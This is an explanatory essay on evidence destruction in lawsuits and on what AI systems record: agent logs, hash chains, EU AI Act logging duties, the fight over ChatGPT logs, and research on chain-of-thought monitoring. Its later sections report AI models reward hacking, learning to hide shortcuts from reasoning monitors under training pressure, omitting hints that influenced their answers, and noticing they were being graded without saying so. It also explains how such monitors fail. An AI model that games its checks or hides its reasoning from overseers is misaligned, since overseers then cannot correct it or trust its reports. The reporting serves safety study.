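The strongest finding concerned officials of the Department of Homeland Security. Federal employee unions, local governments and others had sued over plans to shrink the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). On 11 March 2026, a day after staff were reminded to preserve their messages, Karen Evans, a former acting head of FEMA, cut the disappearing-message timer on a Signal group from four weeks to one. On 11 September, Judge Susan Illston found that Evans had intended to deprive the plaintiffs of the messages. Illston also barred the government from relying on after-the-fact testimony that it had no plan to slash FEMA's staff, according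 to The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie's Goon Deliberately Destroyed Evidence*. Without that bar, officials could have testified about conversations that nobody could check.

Evans had less excuse than most for not knowing the rules, since she had once been in charge of the department's record-preservation policies. Burris, in *Trump officials caught 'intentionally destroying' evidence during court battle*, quotes the ruling on a second official, Joseph Guy, who reinstalled Signal, which wiped his messages, while under a court order to search his phone. A third participant, Kara Voorhies, handed over material showing that both officials had used the app.

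In the Meta case, the missing records described what software had done. The Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest is suing Meta over scam advertisements that used his likeness, and says its AI tools reshaped them. If that is right, Meta may lose the legal immunity that US law gives platforms for other people's content. Data on the finished ads could have shown whether the tools did so. Meta argued that it never held the ads in their final form, because users' devices assembled them. After hearing an engineer's testimony, Judge P. Casey Pitts concluded in August that Meta, which had been on notice since 2019, could have kept the data and chose not to, as Ensegundos.do's *Sancionan a Meta por destrucción de pruebas en un juicio* (2026) reports.

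Pitts barred Meta from arguing that Forrest needed the missing data to prove his case. According to Cyber Daily's *Get Zucked! Meta sanctioned over 'gross negligence' in Andrew Forrest scam case* (2026), he will also instruct jurors to treat each missing record as an instance in which Meta's tools helped create the ad. That would be surprising, because Rule 37(e) requires intent for such an instruction, and gross negligence is not intent. The instruction probably depends on whether the jury finds intent. Ensegundos.do reports that the question would go to the jury at trial, and a judge in the same court took that approach in *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022). According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, the jury in that case could hold the loss against BrandTotal only if it found that the company had acted deliberately.

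Laster's remedy in the WWE case was to presume specific facts true, rather than presume only that the messages were bad for the defendants. POST Wrestling's *Vince McMahon and Nick Khan sanctioned by judge in WWE merger lawsuit* lists five such facts, including that the buyer's offer to help McMahon with the federal investigation had influenced the merger. The defendants could still rebut these facts, but only with "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the usual one of more likely than not. They settled on 7 June, the day before the trial. The ruling probably made a trial less attractive to them, though they may have had other reasons to settle.

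WP Engine, a web-hosting company, asked a court to sanction Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, over destroyed evidence. Search Engine Journal reports that Automattic's chief executive, Matthew Mullenweg, had publicly asked people with inside information to send it to him from a personal phone, using Signal with disappearing messages. In April 2026 a magistrate judge said that WP Engine "plausibly contends" that he deleted relevant documents or let them disappear. But the post does not prove that anyone sent him relevant messages. By October the judge considering sanctions called it "admittedly problematic" but could not see enough to find that evidence had been destroyed, according to *Judge Says He's Leaning Toward Denying WP Engine's Bid to Sanction Automattic* (2026).

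Companies can also use spoliation law against people who testify about them. In August 2026 Meta asked a court to bar the whistleblower Arturo Bejar from testifying for 29 states because he had exchanged disappearing Signal messages with state attorneys general. The judge refused, and Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial* reports that she saw the request as an obvious attempt to eliminate a strong witness.

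### What a missing record proves

The presumption that a destroyed record was unfavourable is called an adverse inference. Lawyers often trace it to *Armory v. Delamirie*, an English case of 1722. A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not give them back. The judge told the jury to value the jewel as if its stones were of the finest quality, unless the goldsmith produced them and showed otherwise.

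The reasoning is that people have an incentive to produce evidence that helps them, so evidence they withhold is probably bad for them. This works for a goldsmith who has the stones in his shop and knows what they are worth. It works less well for a company whose server deletes everything after 30 days, because nobody considered whether a particular message would help or hurt the company.

Invented numbers show how much depends on innocent deletion. Suppose that 30% of companies in some type of dispute had an incriminating message, and that 60% of those deleted it. If only 5% of the other companies deleted the equivalent messages, the probability that a company with missing messages had something to hide is

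0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.84.

If half of the innocent companies also deleted their records, the probability would fall to about 34%, barely above the 30% an outsider would have assumed before learning of any deletion.

Courts can deal with this by requiring proof of intent. Few innocent people shorten a deletion timer the day after a reminder to preserve messages, so that act is much more informative than the loss itself. But the requirement rewards a company that sets a short timer for everyone long before any dispute, because its deletions then look like everybody else's. Failing to switch the timer off later may breach the duty to preserve, but an opponent will struggle to show that it was more than carelessness.

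### When deletion pays

Suppose a document would add $50 million to the damages a company expects to pay, and a court would impose a sanction worth $80 million in total if it caught the company deleting it. Keeping the document costs $50 million, while deleting it costs $80 million × *p* on average, where *p* is the chance of being caught. Deletion is therefore cheaper when *p* is below 50/80, or 0.625.

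"Caught" here means that the opponent notices the loss and then persuades a judge that it was deliberate. If each step has a 50% chance of happening, *p* is only 0.25, and the sanction would have to exceed $200 million to make deletion unprofitable.

In this calculation, a remedy that only cures the harm cannot deter. At best it restores the $50 million the document was worth, so the company comes out ahead if it has any chance of avoiding the remedy. If a copy turns up elsewhere, Rule 37(e) does not apply, and the company again pays about what it would have paid without deleting anything. Orders to pay legal fees are usually even smaller. In 2023 a judge ordered Facebook and its law firm to pay $925,078.51 for misleading conduct during discovery in a privacy case that the company was settling for $725 million. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that the judge called the sum "loose change".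 The misconduct did not involve deletion, but the amount gives an idea of the scale of such orders.

Nobody has measured *p*, because successful deletions leave nothing to count. Two older studies cover parts of the process. Emery Lee of the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, found in 2011 that parties had filed spoliation motions in only 209 of about 132,000 civil cases. This could mean that spoliation is rare or that opponents rarely detect it. Dan Willoughby and colleagues (2010) collected 401 federal cases in which a party had asked for sanctions over electronic evidence, and judges had granted them in 230, or 57%. Their sample came from written opinions and included misconduct other than deletion. Both studies predate the intent requirement, so the success rate for severe sanctions may well be lower now.

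The calculation also treats the company as one person. An employee who deletes a file gains little from the $50 million and could go to prison if a federal agency is investigating. An executive whose own career depends on the file may delete it even when the company would be better off keeping it.

Larger sanctions would do more to deter deliberate deletion, but they would also frighten companies that delete records for ordinary reasons. Gross argues in *A Safe Harbor from Spoliation Sanctions* that the threat of sanctions already leads companies to keep far more electronic material than they need, at considerable expense.

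## What AI systems record, and the laws that require it

Because logging is automatic, the insurer's agent could not settle the patient's case off the record the way the committee could by phone. But the companies that build and run the agent decide what the log contains and when to delete it. The EU's AI Act will start to limit those choices in December 2027.

### What a log can hold

| Part of the log | What it can show | A common gap |
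|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The agent's instructions | The user's request without the company's standing instructions |
| Model version | Which model acted | A product name that covers several successive models |
| Sampling settings | How much chance affected the output | Default settings that nobody wrote down |
| Retrieved documents | What information the agent had | A link to a page that has since changed |
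| Tool calls | What the agent did in other software | The command without its effect |
| Approvals | Who agreed to the action | A click, without what the person saw |

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one partly at random. The sampling settings control how strongly it favours the most likely ones. An investigator who reruns the agent with different settings may get a different letter to the patient. Even identical settings don't guarantee the same result, because computers round numbers, which can make the result depend on the order of the arithmetic, and that order can change with what else the server is processing.

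A logged approval shows that an employee clicked a button, but not that she read the file. The times of her other clicks may indicate whether she did. For example, if she approved forty denials in ten minutes, she can't have read much of the files.

Several companies may each hold part of the log. The model's developer receives the prompt and returns the output, the insurer holds the patient's file and the approvals, and a software supplier may hold the tool calls. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company removes business customers' inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. For customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, it never logs them. An insurer has good reason to want such an agreement because its prompts contain medical records. But unless the insurer keeps its own copy,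 there will be no log when the family's lawyer asks for one.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

A company that holds an ordinary log can edit it. A hash chain makes such edits visible. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. Each log entry stores the previous entry's fingerprint, and the software includes it when computing the new entry's own fingerprint, so each fingerprint depends on every earlier entry.

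A toy version uses small numbers. Each new fingerprint is the remainder when 7 times the previous fingerprint, plus the number in the new entry, is divided by 97. The chain starts from an agreed value, here 5. In this example, the clinic asked for 30 days, a prediction tool estimated that the patient needed 24, and the agent paid for 14. Months later, somebody at the insurer changes the 24 to 14, so that the agent seems to have followed the tool.

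| Entry | Original calculation | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic asks for 30 days | 7 × 5 + 30 = 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Tool estimates 24 days | 7 × 65 + 24 = 479 | 91 | 81 |
| Agent pays for 14 days | 7 × 91 + 14 = 651 | 69 | 96 |

Nobody changed the last entry, but its fingerprint no longer matches. With numbers this small, a forger could easily find other entries that also produce 69. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has published a practical way to find such entries.

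The insurer could still recompute all the later fingerprints and present a consistent false log, so someone outside the insurer has to hold a recent fingerprint. From 1995, a company called Surety published one every week in the classified section of *The New York Times*, where nobody could change it.

Even then, the chain shows only that the entries have stayed the same since somebody deposited the fingerprint. If the software never logged the call to the prediction tool, or recorded a false number to begin with, the chain is still consistent. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with developers' disclosures about training data. An outsider can sometimes test whether a developer used the data it disclosed, but can hardly check that the disclosure is complete without knowing what else to test for.

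A hash chain can coexist with privacy law because the log can store only a fingerprint of the patient's file, while the file is kept elsewhere. If the insurer later deletes the file, as the law may require, the chain stays intact and anyone checking the log can see that the file is missing.

### The EU's logging rules

The AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, a category that includes many uses of AI in hiring, credit scoring, policing and medical devices.

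| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | The deployer, which uses the system in its work | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

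Article 12 defines the log's contents by purpose. The log must help people notice risks and substantial modifications, and let the provider and the deployer monitor the system in use. The article does not mention prompts, model versions or tool calls, or require a hash chain. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must cover the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

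Companies must keep logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the period. Authorities can request the logs. A person affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask the deployer to explain what part the AI system played, but the Act does not give them a right to see the log.

The injured patient might not benefit even in Europe. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. A private insurer's tool for deciding when to stop paying for a clinic stay may fall outside both categories.

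These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Companies that follow a standard the Commission has formally recognized are presumed to comply with the law. When the Commission proposed the delay, the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was still a draft, as was prEN 18229-1, a European standard that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Article 12 is so general that the standards will probably determine much of what companies record.

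### Flight recorders and driverless cars

Aviation law is much more specific. It lists dozens of measurements that an airliner must record, and after a crash a public agency takes the recorder and reads it. Recordings still get lost. When a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and it recorded over the accident because nobody switched it off in time. Later that year, Congress extended the requirement to 25 hours.

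Driverless-car companies in the United States keep their own data and must report certain crashes to the federal road-safety regulator. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise had video of this but left the dragging out of its report. It later admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The AI Act's logging rules resemble this arrangement more than aviation's, because the company keeps the log and an authority has to ask for it.

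### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles to train and run AI models. Other news organizations have since joined, including the *Chicago Tribune* and the publisher Ziff Davis, according to the Free Speech Center's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI*. They want ChatGPT's logs because the logs could show how often it reproduced their articles for users.

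On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order covered conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that keeping these broke its promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days, and that the users had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The order did not affect business customers who used ChatGPT Enterprise or had zero-retention agreements.

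OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025 under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI must still keep the logs it had already saved, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also keep saving new logs from accounts linked to dozens of listed websites, many of them small news sites.

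The two sides disagree about how many conversations the plaintiffs first asked for. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* puts the *Times*'s initial demand at 1.4 billion. In their July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) put their original request at 120 million. They accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step, and Wang ordered OpenAI to hand those over with identifying details removed. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary chats, deleted chats and Enterprise chats. If people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were more likely to delete their conversations, the sample will understate how often people did this.

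District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, as National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports. OpenAI had relied on a wiretap case, but Stein considered the privacy interest weaker here because users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and the company keeps them in the normal course of business. Most users probably didn't expect a newspaper's lawyers to read their conversations. Removing names does not always make a chat anonymous, because people often describe their jobs, illnesses and families in enough detail for an acquaintance to guess who they are.

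To protect them, OpenAI used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions in the sample it first produced in December 2025. Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, about 20 months after the plaintiffs first requested output logs and a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

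In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs that predate its filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI had assembled 78 million de-identified conversations by June 2023, but later told the court that preparing even 20 million would be slow and expensive. They say they learned the full facts only in April 2026, when an OpenAI employee testified for a second time.

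The motion also accuses OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations after the lawsuit began. More than a million of the 20 million conversations chosen for the sample, about 5%, disappeared before OpenAI could produce them, and it substituted others. It replaced 731,402 more because of a "processing error". The plaintiffs count these as another 5%, although they are less than 4% of the sample.

The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI took no steps to comply with the preservation order. The public version of their motion blacks out the testimony they rely on, so outsiders cannot check it. But a stipulation the plaintiffs agreed to in October 2025 refers to separate data tables that OpenAI had created in response to the order. OpenAI therefore seems to have preserved some logs while continuing to delete others.

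OpenAI replied in August that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history" and win without proving their case (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). OpenAI's account of the lawsuit, which runs to 30 October, mentions neither the sanctions motion nor a ruling on it. In early November the parties were still waiting for a decision on whether the judge could settle the main copyright questions without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

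### Whether logs make AI more transparent than firms

The case gives some support to the view that AI systems are easier to investigate than companies. Few companies could give a court a word-for-word record of 20 million conversations between their employees. ChatGPT also has no reason to avoid the word "defect" or to suggest moving a conversation to Signal. A log is more likely to exist than honest minutes of a meeting, and its wording is less likely to have been chosen with a jury in mind.

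After that, the advantage shrinks. A zero-retention agreement keeps an AI system's exchanges out of the developer's records, much as a phone call keeps a committee's discussions out of its files. Getting a usable sample of ChatGPT logs took several court orders, and the public still cannot read it. The logs show what ChatGPT wrote, but not what OpenAI's managers knew about it or intended. For that, the plaintiffs needed the usual evidence about companies, including parts of the journal of OpenAI's president, which Wang ordered the company to hand over in March.

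It is hard to tell how complete most companies' agent logs are, because the companies hold them. The figure for the ChatGPT sample, a loss of about 5%, is unusually precise, but it comes from one party and covers conversations that a court had already ordered OpenAI to preserve. Companies that are not being sued have less reason to keep their logs.

### The khipu problem

The Inca kept accounts on khipus, sets of knotted cords. Many survive, and scholars worked out about a century ago how the knots represent numbers, but they often cannot tell what the numbers counted. Tallam (2026) argues in *The Khipu Problem* that something similar could happen to AI logs when several models, tools and people contribute to the same action. The records would survive, but nobody could combine them into an account of a single decision.

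Suppose one of the insurer's AI agents summarizes the clinic's report, another checks the policy, and a third writes the denial letter. An employee then approves a batch of letters. Each step leaves a log. Six months later, an investigator may be unable to tell which policy check belonged to which patient, or whether the employee approved a particular denial or only the wording of the batch. A hash chain wouldn't help, because it only detects altered logs, and these may be unaltered.

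Tallam calls evidence "structurally unreadable" when an investigator cannot tell which events made up a decision, and distinguishes this from missing or ambiguous evidence. If nobody saved an employee's approval, the evidence is missing, but the investigator knows what to look for. If the log contains a doctor's note and it is unclear whether the note affected the decision, the evidence is ambiguous, and people can argue about it. Tallam recommends that systems block or restrict important actions when they cannot keep a readable record of them.

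A readable record, on this account, lets a later outsider recover seven things without relying on insiders' memories:

- which events belonged to the same decision
- who requested it
- on whose authority the system acted
- what limits applied to its access and actions
- which information it used, which it could have used but did not, and which it could not reach
- which software and models ran
- what the outcome was

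Engineers already handle part of the first item by passing a shared tracking number from one program to the next. The number links the policy check to the letter but doesn't show whether the agent was acting for the claims department or for a cost-cutting project.

Tallam's paper is conceptual and does not measure how often logs become unreadable. Its test is so strict that many decisions by ordinary companies would fail it, including those Valukas investigated at General Motors. Valukas could interview people, but if an insurer has replaced its agents and the engineers who connected them have left, an investigator may have only the logs.

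In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could use logs to find which AI agent caused a task to fail and at which step. The logs came from 127 systems made up of several agents, and human annotators had marked the responsible agent and the decisive mistake in each failure. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but the models in this test had the agents' whole conversation in one place, whereas the family's lawyer would first have to collect it from several companies.

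## A model's written reasoning as a record

The agent's chain of thought, if the company kept it, is the part of the log most likely to explain why the insurer's agent stopped paying. It resembles an internal memo that an employee writes while still deciding. The agent writes it before the letter, unlike meeting minutes, whose author already knows how the meeting ended. The model also works from what it has written so far, so the text can be part of how it reached the decision. But the model may have reached the same decision without it.

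### When a model has to write its reasoning down

A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, and it computes each one by running through its layers in order. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes a token and then reads it as input for the next. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that any long enough series of steps that each depend on the one before has to pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory.

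The agent probably needs to write down intermediate results if it has to add up the days on forty invoices, subtract those already paid and apply a limit that changed in July. It may not need to write anything to decide that an 84-year-old with a broken hip should go home after 14 days. Models often write out their reasoning in such cases too, but only out of habit, which Korbak and colleagues consider less dependable than necessity. Snap judgements and prejudices, which are among the things an outsider most wants to find, need very little text.

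Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning matters by changing it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes experiments that planted errors in a model's reasoning and checked whether the errors carried through the rest of the text. How much the reasoning mattered depended on the difficulty of the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites related work on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after its answer is fixed.

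A chain of thought is faithful if it mentions what influenced the answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to notice misbehaviour. An agent might write that it needs a reason to refuse a patient because of a cost target, but omit that the patient's age also counted. This reasoning is not fully faithful, but it would still alert a reader. A complete account in impenetrable jargon would be faithful but hard to monitor. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore proposes separate measures for how readable the text is and how much of the reasoning it covers.

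### Counting the hints a model leaves out

Researchers usually cannot observe what caused a model's answer, so they introduce a possible cause themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch. The faithfulness rate is the share of such switches in which the reasoning mentions the hint.

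The best-known experiment of this kind is a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they put six types of hint into questions on academic subjects and graduate-level science. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones. Older models probably mentioned hints even less often, since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mentioned such cues significantly more often than models without that training.

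Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and they changed the models' answers 10,276 times. The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 70% of these cases, with rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

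| What the hint claimed | Share of switches in which the reasoning mentioned it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer from the key without authorization | 79.4% |

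The models' reasoning mentioned rule-breaking more often than social pressure. This is reassuring for someone looking for misconduct, but less so for the patient's family, because a note in her file that an earlier review had refused the stay would resemble the hint the models mentioned least.

The rates also depend heavily on the method. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the earlier figure, and thinks the reasons may include more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of a mention. Two ways of scoring the same answers gave Qwen3.5-27B either 68.3% or 98.9%. The method behind the higher figure counted certain key phrases as proof of faithfulness, so reasoning could pass if it mentioned the professor and then claimed to reach the answer independently. Some switches may also have been chance, since a model that wavers between options can pick the hinted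 one without being influenced by the hint. The experiment can therefore show that omissions are common, but a rate from a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of how often an insurer's agent would leave something out.

### Why researchers call the record fragile

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, call readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. The opportunity arises from the usual training method, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the results, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the grader sees only the final answer, training does not reward the model for making its reasoning look respectable. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, whereas few employees would state such an intention in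 a memo that a court might read.

Korbak and colleagues name several developments that could end this:

- Longer training on final answers alone may let the reasoning drift away from ordinary English, because nothing rewards the model for staying readable.
- Developers may score the reasoning itself, for instance to make it shorter or less offensive.
- Training the answers to look good may also change the reasoning, since the same weights produce both.
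- New designs may let models do long calculations in their activations, without writing anything.

### Google's accidental penalty

In October 2026, Google reported that a penalty for reward hacking had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during one training run (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Reward hacking means getting a good score without properly doing the task, such as by writing code that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected results.

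Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that over the course of training, talk of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that shortcut-taking had fallen by more than half.

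This was a small run that did not lead to a Google product. In a similar Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the most likely cause of the fall.

A simplified example shows how training can produce this result. The scores are made up.

1. The model attempts a programming task many times. Its methods and its wording vary, partly by chance.
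2. An honest attempt passes the tests 60% of the time and scores 0.6 on average. A shortcut always passes and scores 1.
3. The grader subtracts 0.8 if the reasoning mentions a shortcut. An openly discussed shortcut now scores 0.2, while a silent one still scores 1.
4. Training makes the attempts with high scores more likely. Open shortcuts become rare, and silent ones gain on honest work.
5. The next round starts with more silent shortcuts, and the grader finds less to penalize.

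Training can select for silence about shortcuts from chance differences in wording, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone. Without the penalty, open and silent shortcuts would both score 1, so training would not favour silence. If the grader could recognize every shortcut from the code itself, both would score 0.2 and honest work would score higher. The penalty teaches the model not to mention its shortcuts because the grader relies on the model's own words to detect them.

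*The Most Forbidden Technique*, a blog post, urges developers to train only on a model's final output and to keep the reasoning for detecting misbehaviour. It discusses *CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 OpenAI paper in which researchers had one model assess another's reasoning and included the assessment in the second model's training score. With light training, this produced more capable and better-behaved agents. Under stronger training pressure, the models learned to hide their intent. A developer who tries the method briefly may therefore see only the benefit.

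OpenAI and Anthropic have had similar accidents to Google's. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally scored the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, in some training runs. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, mostly agreed with this analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Anthropic exposed the reasoning of its Claude Mythos Preview model to the training signal in about 8% of episodes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts this as at least the second such incident at the company. A grader that can see the reasoning does not necessarily punish anything in it, which may be why OpenAI found less damage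 than Google did. Outsiders know of these accidents only because the companies looked for and reported them.

A model could also leave things out of its reasoning without any such training, if it can control what it writes there. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes models' difficulty in doing this as a safeguard. But the difficulty varies between companies' models. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a test of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test did not exist yet.

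### Shorthand, and reasoning with no text

Written reasoning can also become hard to read even if nobody penalizes it. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, described the model's reasoning as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models, with more jargon. The card for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, reports occasional "highly-compressed reasoning", according to *Claude Sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses*.

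One widely circulated example from the Fable card consists of card symbols, arrows, abbreviations such as "t2-dug", three skulls and the word "UNAVOIDABLE". According to NashTech, a software company, readers gave the full text to another Claude model, which recognized a game of FreeCell. The company's blog explains "K♣→t2" as moving the king of clubs into the second free cell, which is probably wrong. The same passage mentions "t8", and FreeCell has only four free cells but eight columns, so "t2" is more likely the second column. An explanation of a single move could therefore be mistaken even after the game had been identified. The rules of a card game at least help to correct such errors, but an investigator reading shorthand about a patient would have no such check.

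Some researchers worry more about tidy reasoning than garbled reasoning. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Bronson Schoen of the AI safety organization Apollo Research argues that garbled reasoning suggests training put little pressure on the text. He would expect a model that had learned to satisfy a reader to produce well-written, virtuous reasoning. On this view, the record that is easier for an outsider to read is harder to trust. But the shorthand in garbled reasoning is still hard to understand, and a garbled record can also be incomplete.

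Some of a model's processing does not appear in its written reasoning. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 found signs that the model had detected that it was being graded, sometimes without mentioning this in its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that a chain of thought can look harmless because the harmful part took place in the activations. They expect this to become more common as models become able to do longer calculations without writing them out.

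### Who gets to read it

Most companies that sell access to closed models show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it. In *Raw chain-of-thought information disclosure vulnerability*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complains that Google replaced Gemini's detailed reasoning with a summary. The full version came back only as an encrypted "thought signature". Google Cloud's documentation confirms that some Gemini models reject requests that lack these signatures. An insurer that built its agent on such a model could save every reply and still be unable to read the reasoning in its files. The family's lawyer would have to get it from the developer, which may have deleted its copy by then.

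The final answer is a poor substitute for the reasoning. Young searched the models' reasoning and their answers separately for keywords about the hints. The reasoning contained them in about 87.5% of cases and the answers in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Keywords are a rough measure, but the gap appeared in all 12 models. The insurer's agent could discuss the cost target at length in its reasoning and send the patient a letter that never mentions it. Young could make this comparison because users of open-weight models can generally see the whole chain of thought.

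Developers have commercial reasons to hide the reasoning, since competitors could use it to train their own models. There is also a safety argument for hiding it. Korbak and colleagues considered recommending that companies show the reasoning to users, who could then report problems, but made no recommendation either way. Publication might push companies to train the reasoning to look safe and avoid legal or reputational trouble, with much the same effect as Google's penalty. General Motors gave its employees a list of 69 words to avoid but still had to rely on each employee to follow it, whereas a developer that trained its model to avoid such words would change everything the model wrote afterwards.

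## Finding the relevant record among millions

The lawyer for the injured patient's family could win every dispute over privilege, deletion and access, and still receive a million documents containing only one useful e-mail about the insurer's cost target. At a minute per document, one person working full time would need about eight years to read them. Some litigants deliberately overwhelm their opponents with documents. The US federal rules discourage this by requiring a party either to sort documents to match the requests or to produce them as it ordinarily keeps them, though the second option is little help if the company's files were always disorganized.

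In American lawsuits, the company that holds the documents normally searches them first and hands over those it considers relevant. Its opponent then searches that set. Either search can miss a relevant document, and the opponent does not normally see what the company did not hand over.

### Recall, precision and elusion

Recall is the share of all relevant documents that a search retrieves, and precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant. Elusion is the share of unretrieved documents that are relevant. Suppose 10,000 of the million documents are relevant, and a search retrieves 8,000 documents, of which 6,000 are relevant.

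| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 6,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Left behind | 4,000 | 988,000 | 992,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

- Precision = 6,000 / 8,000 = 75%
- Recall = 6,000 / 10,000 = 60%
- Elusion = 4,000 / 992,000 ≈ 0.4%

The company could truthfully tell a court that 99.6% of the documents it set aside were irrelevant, even though it had missed 40% of the relevant ones. Even a search that retrieved nothing would have an elusion (the share of set-aside documents that are relevant) of only 1%.

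Anyone can measure precision by reading the 8,000 retrieved documents. Recall is much harder to measure because it depends on documents that nobody has found.

### The lawyers who found a fifth

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested how well lawyers could search for documents by keyword. Two lawyers defending a company in a large lawsuit had just under 40,000 documents in an IBM search system. They wrote 51 requests for information, which two paralegals turned into searches. The lawyers read the results and asked for more searches until they were satisfied that they had at least 75% of the relevant documents, the share they had said they needed for the defence.

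For the 40 requests that Blair and Maron scored, average precision was 79% and average recall was 20%. True recall was probably even lower, because they looked for missed documents by sampling only the parts of the database where they expected to find many.

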